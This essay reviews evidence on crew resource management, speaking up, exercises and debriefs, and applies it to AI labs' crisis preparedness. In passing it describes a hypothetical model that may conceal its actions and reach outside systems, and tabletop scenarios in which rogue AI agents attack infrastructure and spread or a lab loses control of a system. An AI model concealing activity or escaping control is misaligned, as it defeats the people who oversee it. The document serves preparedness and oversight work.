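The crash of Flight 173 helped persuade airlines to train crews to work as a team as well as to fly. NASA held a workshop on this training in 1979, and United began a comprehensive programme in 1981. The training became known as crew resource management. It teaches captains to ask for information and listen to it, and other crew members to share what they know, watch for each other's mistakes and speak up about them. By 1993 the psychologist Robert Helmreich, who had led much of its development, saw that the same principles could help in medicine.

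Hospitals often call this training crisis resource management. According to *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams*, a course usually begins with a lecture or small-group discussion of good teamwork. The team then practises in a realistic simulation and reviews its performance, often with video.

Crashes are so rare that airlines had trouble showing the training prevented any. Researchers measured attitudes to teamwork instead. Labs would have the same difficulty with capability jumps. Medicine is a better place to look for an effect on outcomes, because hospitals have far more patients than airlines have crashes.

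### What team training changes

*A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 studies from emergency care and similar fields. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) covered many kinds of team, but included only studies with an untrained control group and excluded courses that also taught technical skills.

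| Outcome | O’Dea and colleagues | McEwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the course | 4.25 out of 5 | – |
| Knowledge | d = 1.05 | – |
| Attitudes | d = 0.22 | – |
| Teamwork behaviour | d = 1.25 | d = 0.68 (0.55 without outliers) |
| Team performance | – | d = 0.92 (0.58 without outliers) |
| Results for patients | Too little evidence | – |

People liked the training and learned from it. Their behaviour changed much more than their attitudes, perhaps because most of them already valued teamwork. The effect size of 1.25 for behaviour is probably too high as a guide for AI labs, since stricter studies found 0.55. For team performance, the effect size was 0.58, which means the average trained team did better than about 72 per cent of untrained ones. However, 25 of the 45 comparisons behind that figure were laboratory experiments, and only two came from health care.

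The type of training seems to matter. McEwan and colleagues found that lectures alone had no significant effect on teamwork (d = 0.19) and simulations had the largest effect (d = 0.78), though the differences between methods could be due to chance. Courses that covered only one aspect of teamwork, such as planning, had almost no effect (d = 0.05), while those that covered two had a larger one (d = 0.65). A lab should therefore expect little from a talk on communication, and more from an afternoon exercise in which a team has to assign roles, pass on information and deal with a disagreement.

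The evidence on patient outcomes is less clear. *Saving Lives* (Hughes, Gregory and colleagues, 2016), a larger meta-analysis of team training in health care, found benefits at every level, including final results, with effect sizes from 0.37 to 0.89. But a 2026 review, *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, found no study that directly measured deaths. The nearest was a study of a trauma unit that cut its resuscitation time by 16 per cent after team training. The review rated its evidence on clinical results as low or very low certainty.

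### Surgical deaths in veterans' hospitals

One large study did measure deaths. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, introduced team training for its surgical staff in stages from 2006. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had started the programme with 34 that hadn't, using data on 182,409 operations.

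Each hospital in the programme spent two months preparing, then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other over safety risks and to hold a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it, both guided by a checklist. Coaches then interviewed each team by phone every quarter for a year.

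| | Deaths per 1,000 operations before | After | Fall in death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 trained hospitals | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| 34 hospitals not yet trained | 15 | 14 | 7% (could be chance) |

The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate than the others and ended with a similar one. Hospitals that have just had a bad year tend to improve anyway, so some of the fall may not be due to training. Neily and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing hospitals with similar starting death rates, size and complexity. The fall was still about 50 per cent greater in the trained group, with a confidence interval from 10 to 107 per cent.

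That comparison can adjust only for what the researchers measured. The hospitals didn't join in random order, because regional directors chose their preferred dates partly based on how ready each hospital was. Hospitals that were ready for team training may well have had better managers, who would have reduced deaths in other ways too.

Each extra quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. This is consistent with the training having worked, but the hospitals with the most quarters had also joined earliest, perhaps because they were the keenest. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) later found that complications had fallen as well, but their data came from the same programme, so the same doubt applies.

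The training probably saved some lives, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and nobody can tell how much of it came from the briefings, the checklists or the year of coaching. A lab that copied only the one-day course would leave out most of what these hospitals did.

### Training people to challenge a superior

Good roles and clear orders don't help if the person who notices a mistake stays silent. Such silence is common in medicine. In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a survey of trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, 88 per cent of those with clinical experience had had a safety concern in the previous month. More than a third had kept quiet in a risky situation.

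CRICO, which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals, lists reasons that staff gave for their silence in simulated cases. They include respect for authority, fear of being wrong, fear of embarrassing someone and not knowing what to say. Set forms of words address the last of these:

- **The two-challenge rule:** a person who gets no adequate answer to a concern raises it a second time, and if that fails, goes to someone else with authority.
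- **CUS:** the speaker moves from "I am concerned" to "I am uncomfortable" and then to "this is a safety issue".

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) covered 14 attempts in health care to get people to speak up or feel safe enough to do so, with mixed results. After Pian-Smith and colleagues taught trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule, the trainees challenged other doctors more often and more effectively in simulations. But the researchers had told the trainees to expect chances to speak up.

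*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016) reports a stricter test with 71 fully qualified anaesthetists. Before a simulated operation, a randomly chosen half attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. The rest attended it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave the participants a reason to object. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three cases, and only a quarter of the participants challenged the fellow anaesthetist. An experiment of this size could reliably detect a rise from 25 to about 57 per cent but might miss a smaller one, so the workshop may have helped a little.

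Another programme in the review showed new doctors videos of senior physicians describing times when they had found it hard to speak up as juniors. The new doctors' attitudes to speaking up to seniors improved, but their behaviour in tests did not. So if all of a lab's staff say in a survey that they feel free to object, that is weak evidence that they will object.

What the anaesthetists said afterwards helps explain the failures. The obstacle they mentioned most was uncertainty about whether there was a problem, and they also worried about repercussions. Giving people a set phrase doesn't remove either obstacle. Leaders may have more influence than the wording. In one of the more successful programmes, nurses watched videos in which senior staff said they expected and supported speaking up, and the nurses then made their own plans for doing it. Their scores for speaking up improved, while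 a control group's didn't.

Leaders can also do harm without meaning to. In *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance*, Cheney describes an experiment in which trainee anaesthetists had to deal with hidden bleeding in a simulated patient. Those who worked with an impatient surgeon, played by an actor, performed worse than those who didn't. An irritable executive might similarly impair the judgement of the engineers she relies on, even if they speak up.

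### The employee who wants to stop a valuable run

Suppose an engineer notices something odd in the logs of a lab's largest training run. She thinks the model may be concealing part of what it does, but there could be a harmless explanation. Halting the run would cost millions of dollars and delay a launch her friends have worked on for a year. If the company is about to go public, she and her colleagues may also lose money. And if she calls for a halt and is wrong, everyone will know it was her idea.

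Her position is probably harder than the anaesthetists', because they could compare what they saw with normal practice. Other witnesses may not help much. If three engineers notice the problem and each independently has a one-in-four chance of objecting, there is a 42 per cent chance that nobody does. The real figure could be higher, since each may wait for someone else to speak first.

A team member with formal stop authority could halt the run without permission, but she still has to be willing to do it. A lab can make this easier by requiring less certainty than NASA's managers required of the Columbia engineers. Anyone who can't rule out a serious problem should report the concern, and the lead then has to find out whether the problem is real.

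An engineer could report a concern in a fixed form: what I saw, what I'm worried about, what I want, and by when. She might say that the logs show two connections she can't explain, that the model may be reaching another system, and that she wants the run halted within ten minutes unless someone can explain the connections. The lead repeats the concern and gives a decision with a reason. If the lead refuses or can't be reached, the engineer calls a second named person outside the project, whose bonus shouldn't depend on the launch.

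Staff will learn most from how the lab treats the first person who stops a run over a false alarm. If the lab thanks her and treats the lost day as a normal part of the work, others may follow her example. If she is passed over for promotion six months later, no amount of training is likely to persuade them to speak up.

A lab can partly measure whether people speak up by planting a mistake in a drill. For example, the lead orders a halt but deliberately leaves out the copy at an outside testing company. Observers then note how many of the people who know about the copy speak up, how long they take, and whether they try again if the lead dismisses them. Afterwards, the lab should tell everyone that the mistake was deliberate, and it shouldn't record who stayed silent. Otherwise, people will learn to object to everything in drills without speaking up in their real work.

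## Exercises and debriefs: how they work and what they achieve

Exercises range from small drills with a planted mistake to events involving thousands of people. Nearly all of them train participants and reveal faults in plans, equipment or organisation that training can't fix. Organisers often want a single exercise to do both, although a design that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other.

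The US government's standard method for designing and assessing exercises is the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). The *HSEEP manual* (2020), published by the US disaster agency FEMA, separates exercises that people discuss from those they act out. In a tabletop exercise, a group talks through an unfolding scenario. In a drill, people carry out a single function, such as issuing a warning. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations respond in real time with real people and equipment. The table also includes unannounced drills, and the split between its last two columns is a judgement.

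| Type | What it can train | What it can only reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Knowledge of the plan and of colleagues' roles; weighing options aloud | Gaps and contradictions in the plan |
| Functional drill | One procedure, such as cutting off access to a system | Broken tools and missing permissions |
| Unannounced drill | Very little, since each person gets one short attempt | Who answers at 3 a.m., and how quickly |
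| Full simulation | Coordination between teams under time pressure | Faults that matter only when several things go wrong at once |

Practice won't remove anything in the last column. Somebody has to repair it afterwards.

The great weakness of a tabletop exercise is that people describe what they would do without testing whether it would work. If OpenAI had discussed its September incident in a tabletop exercise beforehand, an engineer would probably have said that the automatic shutdown would stop the run, and the group would have moved on. A drill on a test system could have shown that the shutdown was broken. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which acted-out exercises exposed errors that discussions had missed.

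A discussion exercise can pause the scenario, which gives people time to explain their reasons and disagree. This makes it better than a drill for choices with no obvious right answer, such as who should have access to a powerful model. A lab would therefore do better to use drills to practice a halt and discussions to work through release decisions.

Realistic exercises are expensive, and the realism may not add much. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, reviewed research on cheap simulations for hospitals. In the Emergo system, staff move symbols for patients and ambulances on boards. They found that such simulations offer many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises, including practice in communication and decision making, at much lower cost.

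Organisers can run an unannounced drill without deceiving anyone by stating in the first message that it is a drill, because the surprise is in the timing. FEMA advises organisers to have a way to stop any exercise if a real emergency begins.

### One exercise from objective to retest

In FEMA's example of a good objective, staff in "Central City" should issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. The rest of this example is invented, but it follows the HSEEP cycle.

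1. **Objective.** The city wants to know whether it can meet the 15-minute limit. FEMA asks for objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and this one is all five.
2. **Scenario.** A tanker overturns near a school. The planners choose it because it requires an alert, not because it is dramatic.
3. **Injects.** The planners list each new piece of information with its time, sender, recipient and the response they expect. At 10:00, a driver phones to report the crash. At 10:05, a fire crew identifies the chemical as chlorine. The planners also hold one inject in reserve. If nobody has started on the alert by 10:10, the head teacher will phone to ask whether to evacuate.
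4. **Observation.** An evaluator who knows how alerts work notes the time of each step and doesn't help. The alert goes out at 10:22, seven minutes late.
5. **Debrief.** The participants discuss what happened straight away, in what FEMA calls a hotwash, and the evaluators then compare notes. It turns out that the text was ready at 10:09, but it took 13 minutes to reach the press officer who had to approve it.
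6. **Assigned fix.** "Improve communication" would be useless here, because it doesn't commit anyone to anything. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) recommends looking for the root cause and holding fixes to the same five standards as objectives. So the head of emergency planning agrees to let the duty officer approve alerts, and to change the written plan by 1 March.
7. **Retest.** In April, the city tests the same 15-minute limit with a different chemical, at night.

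If the city stops after the fifth step, it has an accurate account of a problem it still has.

Injects are harder to design than they look. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) drew lessons from 25 exercises with 743 participants, mostly students. Designers tended to plan what happens next, as in a story. They found it much harder to plan for a team that never takes the expected action, which is why the reserve inject in the example is useful. Some also built exercises around topics that interested them instead of gaps in the trainees' skills. A lab could avoid this by starting from its own incident records.

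### Hydra and the record of a decision

Timing can show whether an alert was late, but not why a team chose to evacuate a town. Britain's Hydra suites are better suited to examining the reasons for such decisions. Jonathan Crego developed Hydra at London's Metropolitan Police to train people who manage critical incidents.

In a Hydra exercise, small teams work on the same incident in separate rooms. Staff in a control room send them video, phone calls and documents, and follow their discussions through cameras and microphones. Each team logs its decisions and its reasons as it goes. The teams meet at intervals to compare their decisions.

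Putting teams in separate rooms is useful when nobody knows the right answer. If three capable teams reach different conclusions from the same evidence, they learn that the evidence was less clear than it seemed. One large group would probably have settled on the first confident suggestion. Trainers can also see from the log when a team kept putting off a decision, which is easy to miss in a lively discussion.

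A lab could copy most of this with three meeting rooms and a shared document, but it would need enough senior people for several teams, which a small lab may not have.

### What debriefs achieve

A debrief, also called an after-action review, is a structured review of a performance soon after it. The US Army introduced the method in the 1970s, and Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, describe it as the Army's main way of giving feedback after unit exercises. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for child welfare agencies, lists the four usual questions:

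- What did we expect to happen?
- What actually happened?
- What went well, and why?
- What can we improve, and how?

Two meta-analyses have measured the effect of debriefs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples and found that people and teams who held debriefs performed better (d = 0.67). Keiser and Arthur (2020) pooled 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger effect (d = 0.79), though they counted attitudes and knowledge as well as performance. At these effect sizes, the average team or person with a debrief does better than about 75 or 79 per cent of those without one.

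Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018), in *Debriefs*, repeat a popular version of the earlier result, that good debriefs improve a team's effectiveness by 25 per cent. The figure matches a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, so it doesn't mean that a team works 25 per cent faster or makes 25 per cent fewer mistakes.

The true effect on a lab would probably be smaller than either average. Three of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's samples had very large effects (d between 2.8 and 4.7), and without them the average falls to 0.54. The average effect was 1.07 when somebody rated the performance but 0.58 when researchers used an objective measure. Only six samples came from real work rather than simulations, and they averaged 0.56. Many studies also did not assign people at random. A d of about 0.55 is therefore a more cautious guess, which is still a very good result for a meeting that lasted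 18 minutes on average.

Some evidence also comes from real emergencies. According to *Rapid Response After-Action Review*, Couper and colleagues (2013) found that structured debriefs after life-threatening emergencies improved resuscitation and patients' short-term outcomes.

### What makes a debrief work

The two meta-analyses partly disagree about what makes a debrief effective.

| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur, as QIC-WD summarises them |
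|---|---|---|
| A facilitator | d = 0.75 with one, 0.25 without | Teams did better leading themselves; individuals did better with an expert |
| Video or other records | Almost no difference (0.66 with, 0.62 without) | Helpful overall, especially for teams |
| A fixed structure | Larger effects with more structure | Made no difference |

The figure of 0.25 for debriefs without a facilitator comes from only two samples, and only one sample had no structure at all. Keiser and Arthur's larger set of studies is probably the better guide on who should lead a debrief. A lab can hold its first debrief without a trained facilitator, but it should choose the discussion leader carefully, because staff may not criticise a decision in front of the executive who made it.

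Debriefs need records because participants can misremember what happened. The crew of the USS Vincennes remembered a descending aircraft, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing. A debrief that relied on their memories would have made the error more convincing. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor debrief can reinforce an inaccurate account of the event, spread responsibility so widely that nobody is responsible, and lead to groupthink. A lab has an advantage because its systems log nearly everything, so the team can show the access logs before anyone begins to explain what happened.

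Allen and colleagues also list 12 practices that an earlier review recommended for medical teams, including focusing on a few critical issues and holding the debrief soon after the event. Perhaps the most useful for a lab is to discuss the team's process before its results, and to discuss process more often. If a release does no visible harm, a team that started with the result would praise even a hurried decision. Discussing the process first would lead the team to ask whether anybody had said what evidence would change the decision.

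### What participants believe about exercises

The evidence on exercises is much weaker than the evidence on debriefs. A 2017 review by Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues covered 86 studies of health-emergency exercises. According to the summary in ASPR TRACIE's *Topic Collection Cover Page*, a US government reading list, exercises improved participants' knowledge of emergency activities, policies and procedures. Participants also felt more competent and confident afterwards. It wasn't clear whether these gains lasted or led to a better response in a real emergency.

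Most of this evidence is participants' own ratings, usually collected straight after the exercise. People who have just spent an enjoyable day with colleagues will tend to rate it highly. Trainee doctors liked their stress training, although it had no clear effect on their stress. The questionnaires are also a problem. Skryabina designed a new one because there were few reliable and validated tools for evaluating exercises.

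An easy exercise can also leave people overconfident. If an exercise is meant to reveal faults, the number of serious faults it finds is a better measure of its success than participants' satisfaction. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* summarises a set of exercises that found several serious faults, including unclear leadership, weak communication about risk and too few plans for a surge in patients.

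### What predicts success in a cyber exercise

Software can now record what teams do during an exercise, so researchers no longer have to rely on what participants remember. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) studied 76 participants, mostly students, in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. The teams played incident responders at an organisation under attack. They had about 90 minutes to complete up to 18 key tasks, such as blocking a suspicious address or advising a user whose account had been hacked, and they emailed simulated colleagues and officials.

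Borchers and colleagues studied whether teams did better when their communication matched the kind of thinking a task required. They used Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research that runs from remembering facts up to evaluating and creating. Requesting access logs by email counts as applying a known step, while asking whether to inform the national cyber agency counts as evaluating. For each task, they compared the level it required with the highest level in the team's emails. They scored a match as 0, a neighbouring level as 1 and anything further away as 2.

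Each extra point of mismatch multiplied the odds of completing the task by 0.65. If a team with a perfect match had a 70 per cent chance of success, a mismatch of 1 would lower it to about 60 per cent and a mismatch of 2 to about 50 per cent. One cause of mismatch may be that teams ask for more data when the task requires a judgement, which would fit the research on decision inertia.

The effect is real, but the match and the level of thinking together accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in success. The scoring may also have obscured the effect. The researchers gave the worst score to the fifth of tasks that had no emails, yet most of these were simple jobs, such as blocking an address, that required none.

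When given one completed and one failed task, a statistical model that used the full text of the emails and the activity logs picked out the completed one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a model that used only the levels of thinking. Organisers could use a similar model to notice during an exercise that a team is in trouble. The model would not measure whether the team could handle a real attack, because "success" here means completing the tasks that the designers had written down.

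To find out whether exercises help in real emergencies, researchers have to wait for an emergency to follow one. This has happened several times.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, its surge flooded New Orleans and more than a million people left their homes. The planners estimated over 60,000 deaths and recognised that around 100,000 residents had no car and would need transport.

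Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city, and well over a thousand people died. Tens of thousands had stayed behind, many because they had no way to leave, and buses took days to arrive in large numbers.

The planners had foreseen the flood and the transport problem, so the failure was mostly in carrying out known fixes. FEMA had postponed follow-up workshops for lack of money, and the transport plan was unfinished when the storm came. A US Senate committee later found that Louisiana's transport department had done nothing to arrange vehicles, a job it was given in April 2005.

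The exercise did some good. Rescuers used parts of the planning, and most residents with cars got out. But the planners' scenario had water flowing over the levees, and they did not foresee that several floodwalls would break, as happened in Katrina. The death toll was also far below their estimate, which shows that planners can identify the right problem and still misjudge its size.

### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

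In October 2016, the British government held Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. Peters, in *Lloyd*, quotes its final report, which found that preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands" of such a pandemic. The same article reports evidence that the government had kept the lessons secret from local government, which would have to carry out much of the response.

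COVID-19 reached Britain just over three years later. The public inquiry heard that by then the government had finished acting on only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024), a summary for hospital leaders, lists a failure to learn fully from past exercises among the inquiry's main findings. Up to this point, the case resembles Hurricane Pam.

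But Britain also had a failure of foresight, which more work on those 22 lessons might not have cured. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) criticises the only national pandemic strategy, written in 2011, for its focus on influenza. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those would die. For 67 million people, this means

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

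The aim was to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. When officials called the country well prepared, they meant that it should have been able to manage that many deaths, not that it could prevent them. An exercise built on such a strategy can test whether there are enough hospital beds and mortuaries, but it is much less likely to prompt anyone to ask whether the country could test, trace and isolate enough people to stop the disease from spreading.

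Earlier in 2016, officials had held a smaller exercise, called Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. It raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that became urgent in 2020. Some people in government had therefore foreseen a good part of the problem, but their foresight didn't change the main plan.

In *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments consider a wider range of scenarios and not rely on a single reasonable worst case. It also asked them to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan with specific steps.

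Britain has since held a much larger exercise, Pegasus, over three days in September and October 2025. Participants responded to a new enterovirus from an imaginary island (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so the planners did move away from influenza. Publication has been slower. The live part ended on 30 October 2025, and the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promises the full report for winter 2026, about a year later. The government could argue that the three months for publication had not begun, because it planned a further phase on recovery for 2026. Early findings have already gone into the new strategy, which matters more than the date of the report. Still, the organisations that took part have spent a year without the full findings.

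### Manchester and Boston

The Manchester Arena bombing is the best-documented case in which people credit exercises with a better response. On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, local health services had held two exercises. In Elsa, a tabletop exercise, 108 managers and other staff worked with a new plan for sharing casualties among hospitals. In Socrates, staff used the Emergo system to act out their response to a simulated bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 casualties.

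Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain that year, nearly all of them in Manchester. Of those who had taken part in Socrates, 86 per cent said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38 per cent for Elsa. Only 13 had attended Elsa, and some people had attended both exercises, so this isn't a clean comparison of acting and talking.

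Interviews with 21 of the responders are more convincing. The hospitals used the new casualty plan on the night because Socrates had shown that they could handle the numbers in it. One participant kept operating theatre space free for patients with head injuries, which they had not known to do before the exercise. Between March and May, staff had also fixed problems with the blood supply. These specific changes plausibly affected patients' survival, so they are better evidence than a general feeling of readiness.

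The comparison between groups is less impressive. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better trained than those who hadn't (d of about 0.7), but the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the other 17 measures, including how well they thought they had performed. The exercises may still have helped, because some staff who had missed them said they were glad to work beside colleagues who had taken part, and help of that kind would make the groups look alike. But Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence", since nearly all of the evidence is self-reported.

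The hospitals benefited from a recent exercise, but a public inquiry later found serious failures at the arena, where the fire service took more than two hours to arrive. An exercise in May 2016 had shown that the police officer in charge of the first response could be overwhelmed. The force had not solved the problem, and it recurred that night.

The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed three people at the scene and injured more than 260, but everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Officials gave much of the credit to years of joint drills. They may be right, but Boston also had several major trauma centres close by and medical tents at the finishing line, and the bombing happened close to the time of a hospital shift change, when extra staff were available. Nobody can tell how the city would have done with the same advantages and no drills.

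### Failures of foresight and failures to fix

These cases can't show how much exercises help, because people remember the ones that resemble a later disaster and forget the many that don't. An exercise may also produce dozens of lessons, and only hindsight shows which mattered. The cases do, however, show two separate problems that need different remedies.

An organisation that failed to foresee a danger needs a wider range of scenarios, and probably outsiders to write some of them. If it knew about a weakness and left it in place, another exercise will mostly reveal the same weakness again. Fixing it requires someone responsible for the work, a deadline, funding and a retest.

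In the cases here, known but unfixed problems come up at least as often as unforeseen ones. These cases are not a fair sample, because investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster. But the pattern is plausible, since an exercise is exciting and has a deadline, while the repairs compete with all other work. Many emergency services don't even have a routine for reviewing their response to major incidents. In *Evaluation of prehospital preparedness for major incidents on a national level*, a survey of Norwegian emergency services, only half of the 151 respondents reported having one.

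AI labs may find it harder than emergency services do to fix the faults that exercises reveal, because the engineers who could repair a faulty shutdown are often the same people building the next model. A lab could treat a serious fault from an exercise like a real security flaw, so that a launch can't go ahead until somebody has fixed and retested it. This would be unpopular, and organisers might respond by finding fewer faults, so it would help if they didn't report to anyone responsible for the launch.

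### Getting better at the exercise

Teams that practise often may only become good at exercises. They learn to expect that every scripted event matters because someone chose to include it, that trouble starts soon after the briefing, that the written plan will fit, and that everything will be over within hours. In an exercise, everyone would have recognised the July 2026 crash of OpenAI's internal service as a clue, but on an ordinary working day it could easily pass for one of many faults.

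Testing a team on a new scenario can show whether it has learned more than the one it practiced. Suppose a team takes 40 minutes to secure a model in its first exercise and 20 minutes when it repeats the same scenario. If it then takes 38 minutes in a new scenario with the same objective, it has mostly learned the first scenario, whereas a time of 25 minutes means it has learned something more general. The two scenarios have to be about equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee, so a single result shouldn't count for much. It is harder to tell whether the team's skills would carry over to a real and unfamiliar crisis.

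Organisers can make exercises harder to game in several ways:

- They keep the objective and change the scenario each time.
- They include injects that don't matter, and some alarms that turn out to be nothing.
- They ask someone outside the team to write the scenario, ideally someone who wants the plan to fail.
- Now and then, they write a scenario in which following the plan would make things worse.

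The last of these needs care, because a team that meets it too often may stop trusting a plan that is usually right.

Managers can also encourage this problem. If a board wants to hear that an exercise went well, organisers will choose objectives the team can already meet. Ontario's hospitals reported full use of their surgical checklists while deaths hardly changed, and a lab could similarly report a full calendar of successful exercises without being better prepared. The board would learn more from how many of the last exercise's faults have been fixed and how many of those fixes have passed a retest.

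## Exercises on AI crises, with one worked through for a lab

Research groups have run more than a hundred exercises on AI crises since 2020, most of them with players representing governments. The organisers mainly wanted to learn what a government would need, not to train the players. But the players faced some of the same problems a lab would, such as unclear evidence about what an AI could do and very little time to check it.

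### RAND's "Day After AGI" series

The largest series is RAND's "Day After AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree on the definition. Girven, who works on the series, reports that the team ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, for more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so an average run had 13 or 14 players.

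*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. The players, who needed no preparation, acted as the US president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

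In all four runs, players discussed who was responsible, because their advice depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war that required an assertive response. If terrorists were, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A government could hardly prepare to confront China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

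Players partly got around this by looking for "no-regret" responses, which made sense whoever was responsible. One was to isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised. For a lab, a short halt to a training run is a similar response. But uncertainty also led the players to lean towards more aggressive action when they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

RAND has run the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In it, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company says it has already done so and asks the government for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players had to judge whether such technical claims were true. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing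 the government's usual procedures.

In a third scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten runs with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI transforms the biological threat or merely adds to it, and on whether they preferred to restrict models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

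Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so putting pressure on the first developer no longer solved the problem.

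The officials had no agreed definition of when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This fits the British research on groups that stall and gives some support to agreeing on triggers beforehand. But no group in the European exercises had such triggers, so it isn't certain they would have helped.

RAND's notetakers record the questions that players' decisions depended on, and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had. These notes can help a government decide what to build, although players may ask for more when they don't have to pay for it. The notes don't measure how well anyone decided. Girven writes that the series also reveals how decision quality changes as technology speeds up, but Smith and colleagues describe no way of scoring that quality. Many of the 50 players in their four runs weren't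 senior decision makers. Seventeen were current or former officials, and nine of the 12 players in one run were junior analysts.

### Games in which players run AI companies

Intelligence Rising comes closer to a lab's position, because some players run AI companies while others run governments. The teams compete to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. For Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, an outside expert questioned the three lead facilitators about 43 games they had run over four years, almost 200 hours of play. The facilitators had seen the same things happen repeatedly:

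- Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- Teams spied on each other, and often stole model weights or research secrets.
- Governments made policy slowly, mostly in reaction to events.
- Companies and governments rarely cooperated unless a government imposed it, for instance through nationalisation.
- When one bloc was about to win the race, the losing side often used military force to stop it.

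The first of these is the most relevant to a lab. It suggests that a leader who sincerely supports a safety rule may still abandon it under competition, even when the only prize is winning a game. However, the game is designed to create a race, which probably explains some of these patterns. The evidence is also limited to what three people remembered and concluded, and a separate study of the participants had not yet appeared.

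The facilitators' reactions offer a little evidence about whether such games prepare people. They had simulated rapid AI progress for years, yet they write that they were unprepared at a gut level when it arrived in a real product with little warning. They could still reason about what had changed and redirect their work. Three people's impressions can't show that the games helped, but rehearsal might make people better at revising their plans without making them less shocked.

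The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing AI 2027, its 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. It ran them mainly to improve the forecast.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulated crisis at a leading AI lab. The exercise began with ambiguous intelligence that the lab might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference and then a report that China might have discovered AGI. The published account mentions players representing the CIA, the State Department and foreign governments, but none representing the lab's staff. The only player response it reports is one attendee's comment that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

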